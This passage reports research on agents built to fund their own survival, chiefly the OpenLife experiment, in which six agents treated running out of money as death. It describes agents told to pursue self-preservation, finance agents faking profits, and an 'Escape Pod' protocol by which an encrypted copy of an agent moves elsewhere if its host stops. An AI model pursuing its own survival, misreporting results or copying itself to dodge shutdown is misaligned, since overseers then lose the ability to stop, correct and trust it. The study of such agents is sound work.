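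The agent's balance works like a homeostatic variable with a viability boundary at zero and no upper limit. When the balance is low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. When it is critical, the agent looks for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. Its written rules require it to earn its existence through honest work and to accept death rather than harm anyone. Survival is an explicit goal in its instructions, but it is not a reward used to train the model. The rule against harm matters most when the balance is critical, because the agent then has the most to gain by breaking it. The finance agents faked profits, which suggests that developers should test whether agents keep to such a rule under pressure.

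In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks and treated running out of money as death. They removed an instruction in the underlying software against pursuing self-preservation, and told each agent that it was artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but the researchers made other changes in the same period and cannot separate the effects.

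None of the agents earned enough to keep running before a starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. This reduces the survival pressure, since an agent can now keep running just by not overspending. In mid-June, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of them had earned independently. Masumori and colleagues observe that the underlying models are much better at solving problems that people give them than at finding problems whose solutions would keep them running.

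*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, but notes that shutting down its host computer can still disable it, however much money it has. OpenLife's agents devised a partial safeguard against this, the Escape Pod protocol. If an agent's host stops working, the other agents confirm this by consensus, and an encrypted copy of the agent may then move elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues have so far seen no attempts to bypass containment in their experiment, where people control the budget, monitor the agents and can stop any of them.
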